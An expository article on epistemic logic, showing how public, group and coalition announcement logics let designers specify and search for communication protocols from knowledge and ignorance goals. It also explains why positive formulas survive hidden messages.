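# Synthesising communication protocols from knowledge goals with epistemic logic, and when verifiable messages suffice

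## What is a knowledge goal, and how is it written in logic?

Epistemic logic is the formal study of what follows when an agent knows something and what agents can know about each other's knowledge. An agent is anything that can hold information, such as a person, a program or a device on a network. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka laid the foundation of the modern subject in a 1962 book. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1980s, largely because a process in a distributed system has to act on partial information.

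A communication protocol is a set of rules for who sends which message, and when. Usually somebody writes the protocol first and then checks what the agents know once it has run. Protocol synthesis starts from what the agents should know and looks for a protocol that achieves it. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) describes the problem as finding whether a sequence of messages leads from a given specification of the agents' information at the start to another for the end. The specification for the end is a knowledge goal, a formula stating what agents should know, or should not know, after communicating. To have a program solve this problem, a designer needs a precise definition of what it means to have information, and a language in which to write the goal.

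### States an agent cannot tell apart

An epistemic model consists of a set of possible states, a record of which basic facts are true in each state, and, for each agent, a relation linking the states that the agent cannot tell apart. For states s and t and an agent a, s ~_a t means that in s, agent a has no information that rules out t. One state is the actual one, though the agents may not know which.

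Knowledge is then truth in every state that the agent cannot rule out. Logicians write K_a φ for "agent a knows that φ", where φ is any formula, and define it by this clause:

K_a φ is true in state s if and only if φ is true in every state t such that s ~_a t.

The other symbols, ¬, ∧ and ∨, mean "not", "and" and "or", as in ordinary logic. Because φ may itself contain K, the clause also covers knowledge about knowledge.

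Each relation ~_a is an equivalence relation, which means that every state is indistinguishable from itself; if s looks like t, then t looks like s; and if s looks like t and t looks like u, then s looks like u. The logic of such models is called S5, and three principles always hold in it: whatever an agent knows is true, an agent who knows something knows that she knows it, and an agent who does not know something knows that she does not. Philosophers dispute the third principle, and Hintikka rejected it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) describes it as natural in computer science and game theory, where agents are designed to be as rational as logic permits.

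*The Undecidability of Quantified Announcements* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and French, 2024) gives a small example with two facts, p and q, and two agents, Anne (a) and Bill (b). Anne knows whether p is true, Bill knows whether q is true, and each knows this about the other. For instance, p could mean "Anne is free on Monday" and q "Bill is free on Monday", where each has seen only their own diary. The two facts give four states, called "both", "p only", "q only" and "neither" according to which facts are true.

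| Actual state | Anne cannot tell it from | Bill cannot tell it from |
|---|---|---|
| both | p only | q only |
| p only | both | neither |
| q only | neither | both |
| neither | q only | p only |

On paper the model is a square, with Anne's links along one pair of opposite sides and Bill's along the other pair.

Suppose the actual state is "q only", where Bill is free and Anne is not. Anne cannot rule out "neither", but p is false there too, so K_a ¬p is true. She does not know q, since q is false in "neither", and she does not know ¬q, since q is true in the actual state. Bill knows q but does not know whether p is true.

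"Anne knows whether p" is written K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p. This formula is true in all four states, though which disjunct is true depends on the state. It differs from K_a (p ∨ ¬p), which means only that Anne knows a tautology, as every agent does in every model.

The formula K_b (K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p) means "Bill knows that Anne knows whether p". In "q only", Bill considers two states possible, "q only" and "both". Anne knows ¬p in the first and p in the second, so she knows whether p in each, and the formula is true. Bill therefore knows that Anne knows whether p, although he doesn't know it himself. The same method shows that in all four states Anne knows that Bill doesn't know whether p. Since these formulas hold everywhere in the model, they remain true with any number of further K's in front. For example, Anne knows that Bill knows that she knows whether p, and so on without end. Logicians call this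 common knowledge.

Four states suffice for Anne and Bill because each combination of facts occurs with only one distribution of knowledge. Other situations need several states with the same facts. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe an e-mail that fixes a date for dinner. The recipient has read it, but the sender cannot be sure that he has. The model needs one state where the date is fixed and the recipient knows it, one where the date is fixed and he does not know it, and one where no date is fixed. The sender cannot tell the first two apart, so she does not know that the recipient knows. If he replies and she reads the reply, she knows that he knows, but he cannot be sure that his reply arrived. Each further e-mail adds one level of knowledge about what the other person knows but does not establish the next level, whereas a telephone call establishes every level at once.

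### Messages that delete states

A telephone call of this kind is close to what the logic calls a public announcement: a true message that all agents receive at once. Its effect on a model is simple. Delete every state in which the message is false, and keep everything else as it was, both the facts in the surviving states and the links between them. If M is the model and ψ the message, M|ψ stands for what remains. The formula ⟨ψ⟩φ means that ψ is true and that φ is true once everybody has heard it. In full:

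⟨ψ⟩φ is true in state s of M if and only if ψ is true in s of M, and φ is true in s of M|ψ.

Logicians also use a conditional form, [ψ]φ, which means that if ψ is true, then φ holds after ψ is announced. When ψ is false, [ψ]φ is automatically true because nobody can announce ψ. A designer who wants to guarantee that a message is available therefore needs the form with angle brackets, ⟨ψ⟩φ.

The usual full name for a public announcement is "truthful public announcement", which *To Be Announced* (van Ditmarsch, 2020) calls "the misnomer of the year". A truthful speaker says what they believe, which may be false, whereas the logic requires only that the message be true. An announcement also doesn't need a speaker. A light that comes on in full view of everyone counts as a public announcement that the light is on.

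Let the actual state be "q only" again, and suppose a third person who has seen both diaries tells Anne and Bill together "p or q", meaning that at least one of them is free. The message is false in "neither", so that state is removed and the other three stay. Anne knows she is not free, and her only alternative to the actual state was "neither", so she now knows q. Bill's alternative was "both", where the message is true, so he still does not know whether p. In symbols, ⟨p ∨ q⟩(K_a q ∧ ¬K_b p ∧ ¬K_b ¬p) is true in "q only".

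Bill does not find out that it worked. He still considers "both" possible, and in "both" Anne would have learned nothing about q from the message, because it does not rule out her alternative there, "p only". So K_a q is true and K_b K_a q is false.

The effect of a message also depends on who sends it. When the speaker is an agent in the model, "agent b announces ψ" is conventionally treated as the announcement of K_b ψ, since listeners can conclude only that b knows ψ. Suppose Bill himself says "p or q". He knows this only in the two states where q is true, because in "p only" he cannot rule out "neither". His remark therefore deletes both "p only" and "neither", exactly as announcing q would. Anne learns q as before, but this time Bill knows that she has.

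### A true message that announcing makes false

A designer cannot bring about every goal by announcing it. A goal such as K_a q is false before the communication, so it cannot be the content of a true message. Announcing a formula can fail to bring it about even when the formula is true. An example is "p is true and a does not know it", or p ∧ ¬K_a p. Logicians call this a Moore sentence, after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who observed that nobody can coherently assert such a sentence about themselves.

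The smallest model that shows the problem has one agent, a, and two states that she cannot tell apart, one where p is true and one where p is false. If p is true, the Moore sentence is also true. Announcing it deletes the state where p is false, so a now knows p and the sentence becomes false. The same happens in any starting model, because only states where p is true survive the announcement. In all of these states a then knows p, so the second half of the sentence, that a does not know p, is false.

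Somebody else can know a Moore sentence. In "q only", before anyone has spoken, Bill knows that q is true and that Anne does not know it. If he tells her this, it stops being true, because she then knows q. Announcing a message about ignorance can thus make it false, while a bare fact such as q stays true however often people announce it.

### Knowledge, ignorance and mixtures

There are three kinds of knowledge goals: some require agents to gain knowledge, some require agents to remain ignorant, and some combine these requirements.

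Van Ditmarsch gives about the simplest example of a knowledge goal: an examiner knows the result of a student's exam, and the goal is for the student to know whether she passed. Network protocols have similar goals with more layers of knowledge. *Positive Announcements* (Van Ditmarsch, French and Hales, 2018) mentions the alternating bit protocol, which transfers messages by stacking acknowledgements, and TCP/IP, which manages the transfer of packets over the internet and has to allow for lost ones. An acknowledgement tells the sender that the receiver knows the message, and an acknowledgement of the acknowledgement adds another layer. Neither protocol requires anyone to stay ignorant of anything.

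The same paper cites the dining cryptographers protocol as an example with an ignorance goal, which requires that some agent not know something. Each diner can see the result of a coin toss shared with a neighbour, and announces a bit that depends on the coins and on whether that diner paid for the meal. The announcements must not reveal who paid. An ignorance goal is trivial to meet on its own if it holds at the start, because no states are deleted if the agents stay silent. It becomes a constraint when the agents have to say something, as the diners do. It must also hold throughout the protocol, because deleting more states can never restore an agent's doubt about a fact she has come to know.

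Mixtures are typical of security. Ågotnes and colleagues describe Alice, who wants to inform Bob about a scandal p while Eve listens in. A first attempt at the goal, with b for Bob and e for Eve, is

(K_b p ∨ K_b ¬p) ∧ ¬(K_e p ∨ K_e ¬p),

that is, Bob knows whether p and Eve does not. Their own version asks for more. Alice and Bob should have common knowledge of the answer between them, and it should be common knowledge among all three, Eve included, both that this is so and that Eve is ignorant. The reason is that in a security setting one may assume everything about the protocol to be public except the message and the private keys, so Eve too will know when it has finished. They also require Eve's ignorance to last throughout the exchange, which a formula about the final state alone does not secure.

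Which messages achieve a goal depends on how strong its formula is. Suppose the goal is that Anne knows q and Bill does not know whether p. The message "p or q" achieves this in the state "q only" but not in "both", where the message is also true. If the designer adds that Bill should know that Anne knows q, then "p or q" fails in "q only" as well, but the message q works in either state.

Ignorance conditions are easy to write too weakly. The formula ¬K_b p, "Bill does not know that p", is true whenever p is false, since nobody can know a falsehood. Bill could therefore learn that p is false without violating it. A designer who wants Bill not to know whether p is true must also require ¬K_b ¬p.

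Once the goal is a formula, there are two standard computational problems. Model checking means deciding whether the formula is true at a given state of a given model. Satisfiability means deciding whether it is true at some state of some model, with only the formula as input. Neither problem involves searching for messages, which requires formulas that can also include "there is an announcement after which".

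### What the picture leaves out

The agents in these models know every logical truth and every consequence of what they know. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it as the principal complaint against epistemic logic. If a goal requires Bob to know a fact, the logic can overstate what Bob knows, because a real Bob may have all the necessary information and still fail to put it together. If a goal requires Eve not to know a fact, the assumption is cautious, because a real eavesdropper cannot deduce anything from the messages that an ideal reasoner cannot. It may even be too cautious, since Eve counts as knowing anything that her data determine, however long the calculation would take.

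The facts do not change while the agents talk, so an announcement can change what they know about p but not p itself. This restriction is for convenience. *The logic of ontic and epistemic change* (van Ditmarsch and Kooi, 2006) removes it with a logic whose events can change both the facts and what agents know about them.

The logic assumes that messages are true and that everyone accepts them without question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) calls these assumptions unrealistic in many everyday situations, and more elaborate logics exist for agents who doubt what they hear. The assumptions are more realistic in a protocol than in conversation, provided that the agents follow the rules and can check what they receive.

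Finally, everyone receives a message at the same moment, and everyone knows that everyone has. The dinner e-mail breaks this assumption. After a public announcement of the date, both parties know it, know that the other knows it, and so on through every layer, which they can never achieve by e-mail.

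## How does the search for a protocol become a logical question?

The formula ⟨ψ⟩φ is enough for a designer who already has a message ψ and wants to check that it achieves the goal φ. A designer who has only the goal needs a formula that mentions no particular message. Balbiani, Baltag and colleagues (2008), in *‘Knowable’ as ‘known after an announcement’*, reach one in small steps. If p is true, announcing p lets agent a know it, so ⟨p⟩K_a p is true. Hence there is some formula ψ for which ⟨ψ⟩K_a p is true. They then add an operator to the language that means "there is an announcement after which". With ⟨!⟩ as the symbol for it, the truth clause is:

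The formula ⟨!⟩φ is true in state s of model M if and only if ⟨ψ⟩φ is true in s for some quantifier-free formula ψ.

Logicians call ⟨!⟩ a quantifier because it generalises over messages. A witness is a message ψ that makes the claim true. The logic is called arbitrary public announcement logic (APAL). The conditional form of the quantifier, [!]φ, means that φ is true after every announcement.

Van Ditmarsch and French point out in *Quantifying over boolean announcements* (2017) that a designer who does not know whether a protocol exists can, in principle, write the claim that one exists as a formula and run a model checking or satisfiability procedure on it.

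A positive answer does not by itself provide a protocol. The formula ⟨!⟩(K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p), "there is an announcement after which a knows whether p", is true in every state of every model, because p can be announced where it is true and ¬p where it is false. Balbiani and colleagues prove that no single message works everywhere. Such a message would have to be true in every state, so announcing it would remove no states, and a would have to know whether p already.

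### What counts as a possible message

The clause allows only quantifier-free witnesses, meaning formulas that do not contain ⟨!⟩. Without this restriction the definition would be circular, because ⟨!⟩φ would be a candidate witness for itself. To work out the effect of announcing it, one would first have to know in which states it is true, which is what the clause is meant to define.

The restriction rules out little, since a witness can still express anything about facts and knowledge. It may also contain announcement operators such as ⟨χ⟩, but these add no expressive power because every formula of public announcement logic is equivalent to one without them.

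Balbiani and colleagues also considered a definition that avoids formulas and lets the quantifier range over all sets of states that include the actual one. They rejected it because it allows effects that no message could have. Suppose Bill knows whether q and Anne does not, which takes two states to model. Now add a copy of both, and let Bill be unable to tell the original q-state from its copy. The copy changes nothing about what anyone knows. But if we delete the original state where q is false and keep its copy, Anne knows q in the original q-state, which is the actual one. Bill still considers the copied q-state possible, and there Anne does not know q. No sentence is true in a state and false in its exact copy, so no message could have this effect.

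The witness may, however, contain facts that do not occur in the goal. Suppose the goal is that Anne knows q but Bill does not know that she does, K_a q ∧ ¬K_b K_a q. If q is the only fact in the model, no message can achieve this goal, because the only informative message is q itself, which also lets Bill know that Anne knows q. In the example with the two diaries, the message "p or q" achieves the goal in the state "q only". Balbiani and colleagues use models like these to prove that, with two or more agents, APAL can express things that no quantifier-free formula can. Any quantifier-free formula contains only finitely many facts, and whether a suitable message exists can depend on a fact outside the formula.

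### From a puzzle about knowability to a logic of protocols

Public announcement logic goes back to a 1989 paper by Jan Plaza. The quantifier came from an older puzzle in philosophy. In 1963 Frederic Fitch considered the thesis that every truth can be known. Suppose p is true and nobody knows it. Then "p is true and nobody knows it" is also a truth, so by the thesis somebody could know it. But anyone who knew it would know p, which would make it false that nobody knows p. So if every truth can be known, every truth is already known.

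In 2004 Johan van Benthem proposed to read "knowable" as "known after some announcement", and Balbiani and colleagues built the logic APAL on that reading. In APAL, an agent a can never come to know the Moore sentence p ∧ ¬K_a p, even when it is true. But for any φ, announcing the truth value of every fact that φ mentions lets a know whether φ is then true. After such an announcement, a knows that the Moore sentence is false.

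APAL's messages have no specified sender. In the same year, Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch (2008), in *Coalitions and Announcements*, asked what the agents themselves can achieve by speaking, and introduced two further logics. They took the question from Marc Pauly's coalition logic, which describes what a group can bring about whatever everyone else does.

### What Anne and Bill can bring about

In group announcement logic (GAL), the members of a group G speak simultaneously, and each says something that he or she knows. If the members are 1, …, k, the clause is:

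⟨G⟩φ is true in state s of M if and only if there are quantifier-free formulas ψ_1, …, ψ_k such that ⟨K_1 ψ_1 ∧ … ∧ K_k ψ_k⟩φ is true in state s of M.

The agents outside G hear the message but say nothing.

Let the actual state again be "q only", where Bill is free and Anne is not. Anne knows the same things in any two states she cannot tell apart, so her announcements cannot separate them. Her only options are to say nothing new or to reveal that she is not free. Bill can likewise say nothing new or reveal that he is free. Combining their choices gives four possible outcomes.

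| | Bill says nothing new | Bill says he is free |
|---|---|---|
| **Anne says nothing new** | All four states remain, and nobody learns anything | "q only" and "both" remain, and Anne knows q |
| **Anne says she is not free** | "q only" and "neither" remain, and Bill knows ¬p | Only "q only" remains, and each knows both facts |

Anne alone can bring it about that Bill knows whether p, so ⟨a⟩(K_b p ∨ K_b ¬p) is true. Bill alone can bring it about that Anne knows whether q. Achieving both outcomes requires both of them, so ⟨ab⟩ applied to the conjunction is true, while ⟨a⟩ and ⟨b⟩ applied to it are false. An outsider who has seen both diaries can do more than the pair, because the message "p or q" leaves three states and no cell of the table leaves three. For the goal that Anne knows q without Bill knowing that she does, ⟨!⟩ is therefore true and ⟨ab⟩ is false.

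Coalition announcement logic (CAL) lets the other agents speak as well. With 1, …, n as all the agents, its clause is:

⟨[G]⟩φ is true in state s of M if and only if there are quantifier-free formulas ψ_i, one for each i in G, such that each K_i ψ_i is true in s and, for all quantifier-free formulas ψ_j, one for each j outside G, [K_1 ψ_1 ∧ … ∧ K_n ψ_n]φ is true in s.

The square brackets ensure that only truthful interventions count. If an outsider picks something he does not know, the joint message is false and the conditional holds automatically.

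In the table, Anne chooses a row and Bill chooses a column, and Anne can enforce a goal if it holds in every cell of some row. She can enforce that Bill knows whether p, since he knows it in every cell of the bottom row. She cannot enforce that she stays ignorant of whether q, since each row has a cell in which Bill has told her, so ⟨[a]⟩¬(K_a q ∨ K_a ¬q) is false. But ⟨a⟩¬(K_a q ∨ K_a ¬q) is true, because she stays ignorant if Bill keeps quiet.

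Galimullin and Alechina (2018) give a similar example in *Coalition and Group Announcement Logic*. Two passengers on a train know that it has not yet passed Manchester, and a third, who has just woken up, does not. The two can keep the third ignorant if both say nothing of interest, but one of them alone cannot if the other wants to talk. The examples involve ignorance because knowledge of a fact survives every further message, so nobody can spoil a goal that requires only such knowledge. Alechina, van Ditmarsch and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Expressivity of Quantified Group Announcements* that counter-announcements can defeat a coalition because its goals may require ignorance.

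In CAL, everyone speaks at the same moment. Galimullin and Alechina prove that whatever a coalition can achieve against simultaneous announcements, it can also achieve when the others reply afterwards, because the others could have made any later reply at the start in conditional form. For example, a passenger who has just woken up can say, "If you tell me that we have not passed Manchester, I will know it." Van Ditmarsch reports that the converse fails. A plan that works against every later reply may still fail against a simultaneous announcement, because the coalition's own message can remove the only difference between two states, after which the others can no longer separate them.

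### How a conversation becomes one announcement

The quantifiers range over single announcements, but protocols usually have several. In APAL this makes no difference, because announcing α and then β has the same effect as the single announcement α ∧ [α]β. A state remains after both announcements exactly when α is true in it and β is true in it once α has been announced.

The brackets matter when the second message is about knowledge. Suppose the outsider tells Anne and Bill "p or q" and then adds "Anne now knows that Bill is free". The combined message is "p or q, and once she has heard this, Anne knows q", rather than "p or q, and Anne knows q", which is false before anyone has spoken. The combined message is true only in the state "q only", because Anne can infer q only if she herself is not free. Bill therefore learns from the second remark that Anne is not free.

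Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch show that a group can always combine successive announcements into one, even though each speaker has to know their part of the combined message from the start. An agent's second announcement keeps some of the sets of states that she can't tell apart and deletes others, and she could have made the same choice at the start. She already knew the stronger statement but held part of it back. Hence ⟨G⟩⟨G⟩φ implies ⟨G⟩φ. When agents take turns, the silent ones count as announcing a tautology, so ⟨ab⟩φ covers every finite public conversation between a and b.

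This allows a very short specification of a safe protocol. Take Alice (a), Bob (b) and the eavesdropper Eve again. Let φ be the information that Alice and Bob want to share, and ψ the ignorance condition on Eve. The pattern, which both van Ditmarsch and Ågotnes and colleagues give, is:

ψ → ⟨ab⟩(φ ∧ ψ)

The formula means that if Eve is ignorant now, Alice and Bob can say things they know to be true, with Eve listening, so that afterwards the information is shared and Eve is still ignorant.

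The formula checks Eve's ignorance at the start and at the end. If ψ means only that she does not know some fact, checking at the end is enough. But if ψ also requires everyone to know that she is ignorant, it can fail during the conversation and become true again later, and the merged formula does not detect this failure.

### Knowing that a message works and knowing which one

Merging also hides something more serious. Suppose Pat and Quinn have applied for jobs, and everyone knows that at least one of them got an offer. Let p now mean that Pat got an offer and q that Quinn did. Alice knows that both did. Bob has heard one of the two outcomes, but Alice does not know which. Eve has heard neither. Alice wants Bob to know that both got offers, and Eve not to know this.

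Bob has in fact heard about Pat. If Alice says "Quinn got an offer", Bob knows about both and Eve only about Quinn, so the pattern holds. But for all Alice knows, Bob may have heard about Quinn instead, in which case he learns nothing from her remark and she should have named Pat. No remark works in both cases. If she names both candidates, Eve learns everything, and the same happens if she says "they had the same result", since everyone knows that there was at least one offer. Alice also can't correct a wrong guess, because once she has named the wrong candidate, anything that completes Bob's knowledge completes Eve's too.

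A conversation solves the problem. Bob first says, "I know whether Pat got an offer", without giving the answer. Eve still cannot rule out any of the three possible results, but Alice now knows that she should name Quinn. Merging combines the two statements into one joint announcement, in which Alice names Quinn as Bob says that he knows about Pat. The same states survive, and ⟨ab⟩(φ ∧ ψ) is true. But in the merged version Alice has to choose before she hears Bob, so she succeeds by luck.

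This is why Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch call the truth of such a formula necessary but not sufficient for a safe protocol. In one of their card puzzles, a pair of simultaneous announcements succeeds, but if one player had chosen another, equally suitable announcement, the eavesdropper would have learned the whole deal. Ågotnes and colleagues add that in a security setting an agent will typically speak only if she knows, rather than merely considers it possible, that the eavesdropper stays ignorant. For this reason some tasks need three or more announcements, even though the logic can always merge them into one.

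Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch distinguish three strengths of ability. Write γ for Alice's whole goal, φ ∧ ψ.

- ⟨a⟩γ: there is an announcement by Alice that achieves γ.
- K_a⟨a⟩γ: Alice knows that there is an announcement by her that achieves γ.
- For some message χ, K_a⟨K_a χ⟩γ: there is an announcement that Alice knows achieves γ.

In the example, Alice has the middle ability on the list but not the strongest. She would lose even the middle one if she thought Eve might have heard the same news as Bob, because any remark that completed Bob's knowledge would then also complete Eve's. She would still have the weakest ability, as long as Eve had in fact heard nothing.

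Philosophers distinguish knowing that some message works (knowledge *de dicto*) from knowing of a particular message that it works (knowledge *de re*). *De Re Updates* (2021) recounts Hintikka's observation that expressions such as "knowing what" and "knowing who" are about knowledge of objects, which the standard logic of "knowing that" does not capture well.

GAL can nevertheless express the strong ability for a single speaker as ⟨a⟩K_a γ, which means that Alice can say something after which she knows that the goal γ holds. This works because her own announcement never deletes a state that she considers possible, so if she knows γ afterwards, the same message would have worked in every one of those states. ⟨a⟩K_a γ always implies K_a⟨a⟩γ, but the converse can fail.

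The device fails with two speakers. After the lucky joint announcement about Pat and Quinn, Alice has heard Bob and knows that the goal holds, so ⟨ab⟩K_a γ is true even though, when she chose her words, she did not know that the goal would hold.

Logics of knowing how have a dedicated operator for the strong ability. Wang and de Haan (2026), in *The Model Checking Problem for Distributed Knowing How is Δ₂ᵖ-Complete*, describe two traditions. In one, an agent knows how to achieve a goal if it has a plan of several steps that it can carry out, that always ends, and that guarantees the goal. In the other, a group knows how if it has a single joint action that ensures the goal. The logic they study combines the two. A group's strategy assigns one action to each set of states that the members could not tell apart even if they pooled their information. The group knows how to achieve φ if some strategy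 always ends, and ends only where the pooled information guarantees φ.

The algorithm works backwards from the sets of states in which the goal holds throughout. It repeatedly adds every set for which some joint action is possible in every state of the set and leads only to sets already on the list, stopping when there are no more to add. The decision problem is complete for Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with an NP oracle.

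The actions in this logic are arbitrary transitions between states and need not be announcements. Pooling information is a strong assumption for a secret exchange, because Alice and Bob can do it only by talking, and Eve hears what they say. Together they have all the information needed to choose the right candidate to name, so in the pooled sense they know how to reach their goal before either has spoken.

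## Why is knowledge of a fact easier to verify than ignorance?

The quantifiers ⟨!⟩, ⟨G⟩ and ⟨[G]⟩ allow messages about ignorance, such as "Eve does not know the answer". In the logic such a message is true by stipulation, but a real receiver needs a reason to accept it, and a good one is hard to find. In *Positive Announcements*, van Ditmarsch and colleagues therefore exclude such messages from the search for a protocol. They argue that knowledge of a fact is stable and easy to verify, while ignorance is fragile and typically hard to verify.

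An observer can verify that Anne knows p by being there when she hears it. In a security protocol, he can check that the message reached her. He can also read a blockchain ledger, a shared record of time-stamped entries that is hard to alter. These methods can't verify ignorance because, however many messages the observer has watched, Anne may have learned p from one he missed. To conclude that she does not know p, he has to assume that no private channels exist and that nobody has secretly sent her a message.

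An observer can establish K_a p from a single event, Anne hearing p, because it removes all the states where p is false from those she considers possible. To establish ¬K_a p, he would have to show that no event has ever removed the last of those states. Ignorance might be easier to verify if he could inspect Anne's set of states directly, because K_a p is a claim about every state she cannot rule out, whereas ¬K_a p requires only one such state in which p is false.

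Many protocols do not need messages about ignorance. Their messages convey only that somebody knows a fact, and ignorance appears only in the conditions that must hold throughout the protocol or at its end. The dining cryptographers, for example, have an ignorance goal but publicly announce only the values of bits they know.

### Statements that no announcement can make false

The formal counterpart of this argument is a restricted language. The positive formulas are those that the following grammar generates, where p is any fact and a any agent:

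φ ::= p | ¬p | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | K_a φ

In a positive formula, a negation can appear before a fact but never before a K. So K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p, "Anne knows whether p", is positive, and so is K_b (K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p). The formulas ¬K_a p and K_b ¬K_a p are not positive, because both have a negation before K_a. "If Anne knows p, then q" is not positive either, because it means ¬K_a p ∨ q.

A positive formula that is true in a state remains true there after any public announcement that can be made in that state. The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. Let ψ be the announced message and M the model before the announcement.

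For p and ¬p the claim holds because an announcement does not change the facts in the surviving states. If it holds for two formulas, it also holds for their conjunction and their disjunction. That leaves K_a φ, where we may assume that the claim holds for φ in every surviving state. Suppose K_a φ is true in state s of M. Then φ is true in every state that Anne cannot tell apart from s. After the announcement, the states she cannot tell apart from s are the ones among these in which ψ was true. Since φ was true in each of them before the announcement, by assumption it is still true. So K_a φ is true in s of M|ψ.

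The argument fails for ¬K_a φ. This formula is true because φ is false in some state that agent a considers possible, and the announcement may delete that state.

A positive formula therefore survives its own announcement, and announcing it again has no further effect. Saraf and Sourabh (2012), in *Characterizing Successful Formulas*, cite a theorem by van Benthem and others that, for models with arbitrary relations, a formula survives every deletion of states if and only if it is equivalent to a universal (that is, positive) formula. So on these models, the grammar excludes no formula with this stability, up to equivalence. Yamada (2026), in *Properties of Public Announcements as Operators*, places this result in a larger family of equivalent conditions, one of which is that the formula stays true when individual links between states are removed but the states remain.

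### Messages that others do not notice

Public announcements pose no problem for an observer, because he hears them too. The verification argument concerns hidden messages, which cannot be represented by deleting states. After a hidden message, the agents who did not receive it must consider it possible that somebody sent it and also that nobody did, so the model may need more states. In *Refinement Modal Logic*, Bozzelli, van Ditmarsch and colleagues (2018) study a relation between models that covers both public announcements and hidden messages.

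Let M be the model before the communication and M′ the model after it. A refinement relation links states of M with states of M′ in such a way that two conditions hold whenever it links s with s′:

- Atoms: the same facts are true in s and s′.
- Back: for every agent a and every state t′ of M′ with s′ ~_a t′, there is a state t of M with s ~_a t that the relation links with t′.

If such a relation links the actual state of M with the actual state of M′, then M′ is a refinement of M. The "back" condition means that every possibility an agent considers afterwards can be traced back to one she considered before. The converse is not required, so old possibilities may vanish. If we add that requirement, which logicians call "forth", the relation becomes a bisimulation, and linked states then satisfy the same formulas about facts and knowledge.

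A public announcement is the simplest kind of refinement, which links each surviving state with itself. In general, a refinement can link one old state to several new ones, so the model can grow. Bozzelli and colleagues show that every refinement can be produced by first copying states without changing what anybody knows, then removing parts of the enlarged model.

Refinement also preserves the truth of positive formulas, and the proof differs from the earlier one only in the step for K_a φ. Suppose K_a φ is true in s, and the relation links s with s′. Take any state t′ that Anne cannot tell apart from s′. By the "back" condition, t′ is linked with some state t that she cannot tell apart from s. Since φ is true in t, it is also true in t′ by the induction hypothesis. This holds for every such t′, so K_a φ is true in s′.

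The result applies to hidden messages because any event that only gives agents information, openly or privately, turns a model into one of its refinements, as Bozzelli and colleagues prove. Once an observer has established a positive formula, private messages that the agents exchange later therefore can't make it false.

In *Positive Announcements*, van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove a converse for models in which no agent considers infinitely many states possible. If every positive formula true in s is also true in s′, then s′ is the actual state of a refinement. For the proof, link two states whenever every positive formula true in the first is also true in the second. The "atoms" condition holds because p and ¬p are both positive. Suppose "back" fails. Then after the communication Anne considers some state t′ possible that is linked with none of her earlier possibilities t_1, …, t_n. So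 for each t_i there is a positive formula φ_i that is true in t_i and false in t′. Then K_a (φ_1 ∨ … ∨ φ_n) is a positive formula that was true before and is false now, which contradicts the assumption that positive formulas carry over. So in these models, every positive formula is preserved exactly when agents only gain information.

### A tip that may never have been given

Suppose Bill sits on a prize jury, and let p mean that Anne has won. Bill knows whether p, Anne does not, and Bill knows that she does not. A model of this situation needs only two states, "won" and "lost", and only Anne cannot tell them apart.

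Now suppose that another juror may have secretly told Anne that she has won, and that Bill cannot find out whether this happened. If Anne has lost, there is no such news to give her, so there are three possible states.

| Actual state | Anne cannot tell it from | Bill cannot tell it from | Does Anne know p? |
|---|---|---|---|
| won, no tip | lost, no tip | won, tip | no |
| won, tip | – | won, no tip | yes |
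| lost, no tip | won, no tip | – | no |

Suppose the actual state is "won, no tip". Anne is as ignorant as she was before, but Bill cannot rule out "won, tip", where she knows that she has won. So the formula K_b ¬K_a p, which was true at the start, is now false. Bill has lost his knowledge of Anne's ignorance because somebody might have spoken to her, even though nobody sent a message or learned a fact.

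The new model is a refinement of the old one. The refinement links "won" to both new states in which Anne has won, and "lost" to "lost, no tip", so linked states agree on the facts. In "won, no tip", Anne considers that state and "lost, no tip" possible, and these are linked to "won" and "lost", which she could not tell apart before. Bill considers the two winning states possible, and both are linked to "won". In "won, tip", Anne considers only that state possible, and it is linked to "won". "Forth" fails here because the tip ruled out "lost", so that old possibility has no counterpart among the states she now considers possible.

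So every positive formula that was true remains true. Bill still knows p. Anne still knows that Bill knows whether p, since in each of the three states he either knows p or knows ¬p. That statement also remains true with any number of further K's in front. Bill did lose some knowledge, in the sense that the formula that became false begins with K_b, but it was knowledge of someone else's ignorance, so he could have it only while that ignorance lasted.

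The example is a variant of one that van Ditmarsch works out, as do Bozzelli and colleagues. In their version, agent b does not know whether p either, and afterwards he cannot tell any of the three states apart.

Goals of this kind are quite ordinary. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues' introduction to epistemic logic, Ann has e-mailed Bob about dinner, and Bob has a roommate called Charlie. Bob might want to know that Charlie doesn't know about the dinner, which is K_b ¬K_c m, where m is the content of the e-mail. Bob can be sure that he hasn't told Charlie himself, but he can't be sure that Ann hasn't.

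Designers of security protocols partly avoid the problem by assuming that an eavesdropper intercepts every message between the participants. *Positive Announcements* explains that this is the worst case in various protocols, and that it makes all the messages in effect public announcements. If the eavesdropper stays ignorant even then, nobody has to check who was listening. The assumption doesn't cover a participant who passes the secret on outside the protocol.

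### Can an agent vouch for her own ignorance?

There is one person who seems well placed to verify that Anne does not know p, namely Anne. The S5 principle that agents know of their own ignorance is called negative introspection:

¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ

If Anne does not know φ, she knows that she does not know it, because the indistinguishability relations are equivalence relations. Suppose she does not know φ in state s. Then there is a state t that she cannot tell apart from s and in which φ is false. If u is any state that she cannot tell apart from s, she cannot tell u apart from t either, so she does not know φ in u. Her ignorance therefore holds in every state she considers possible in s, so she knows that she does not know φ.

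So Anne could say, "I don't know whether I have won." If she is telling the truth and Bill believes her, he again knows that she is ignorant. Unlike a Moore sentence, her remark does not become false when she says it. Saraf and Sourabh list ¬K_a p among the formulas that remain true after being announced. If Anne considers a state possible in which p is false, she does not know p in that state either, so the announcement does not remove that state.

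Bill has to take Anne's word for it. If she had received the tip and wanted to protect her source, she would say the same thing. But she can often demonstrate knowledge. A student who knows the answer to an exam question can leave the page blank, but one who doesn't know it can write it down only by luck. Guessing often works when a question has two possible answers, but almost never for a long password. There is no comparable test that only an ignorant person can pass.

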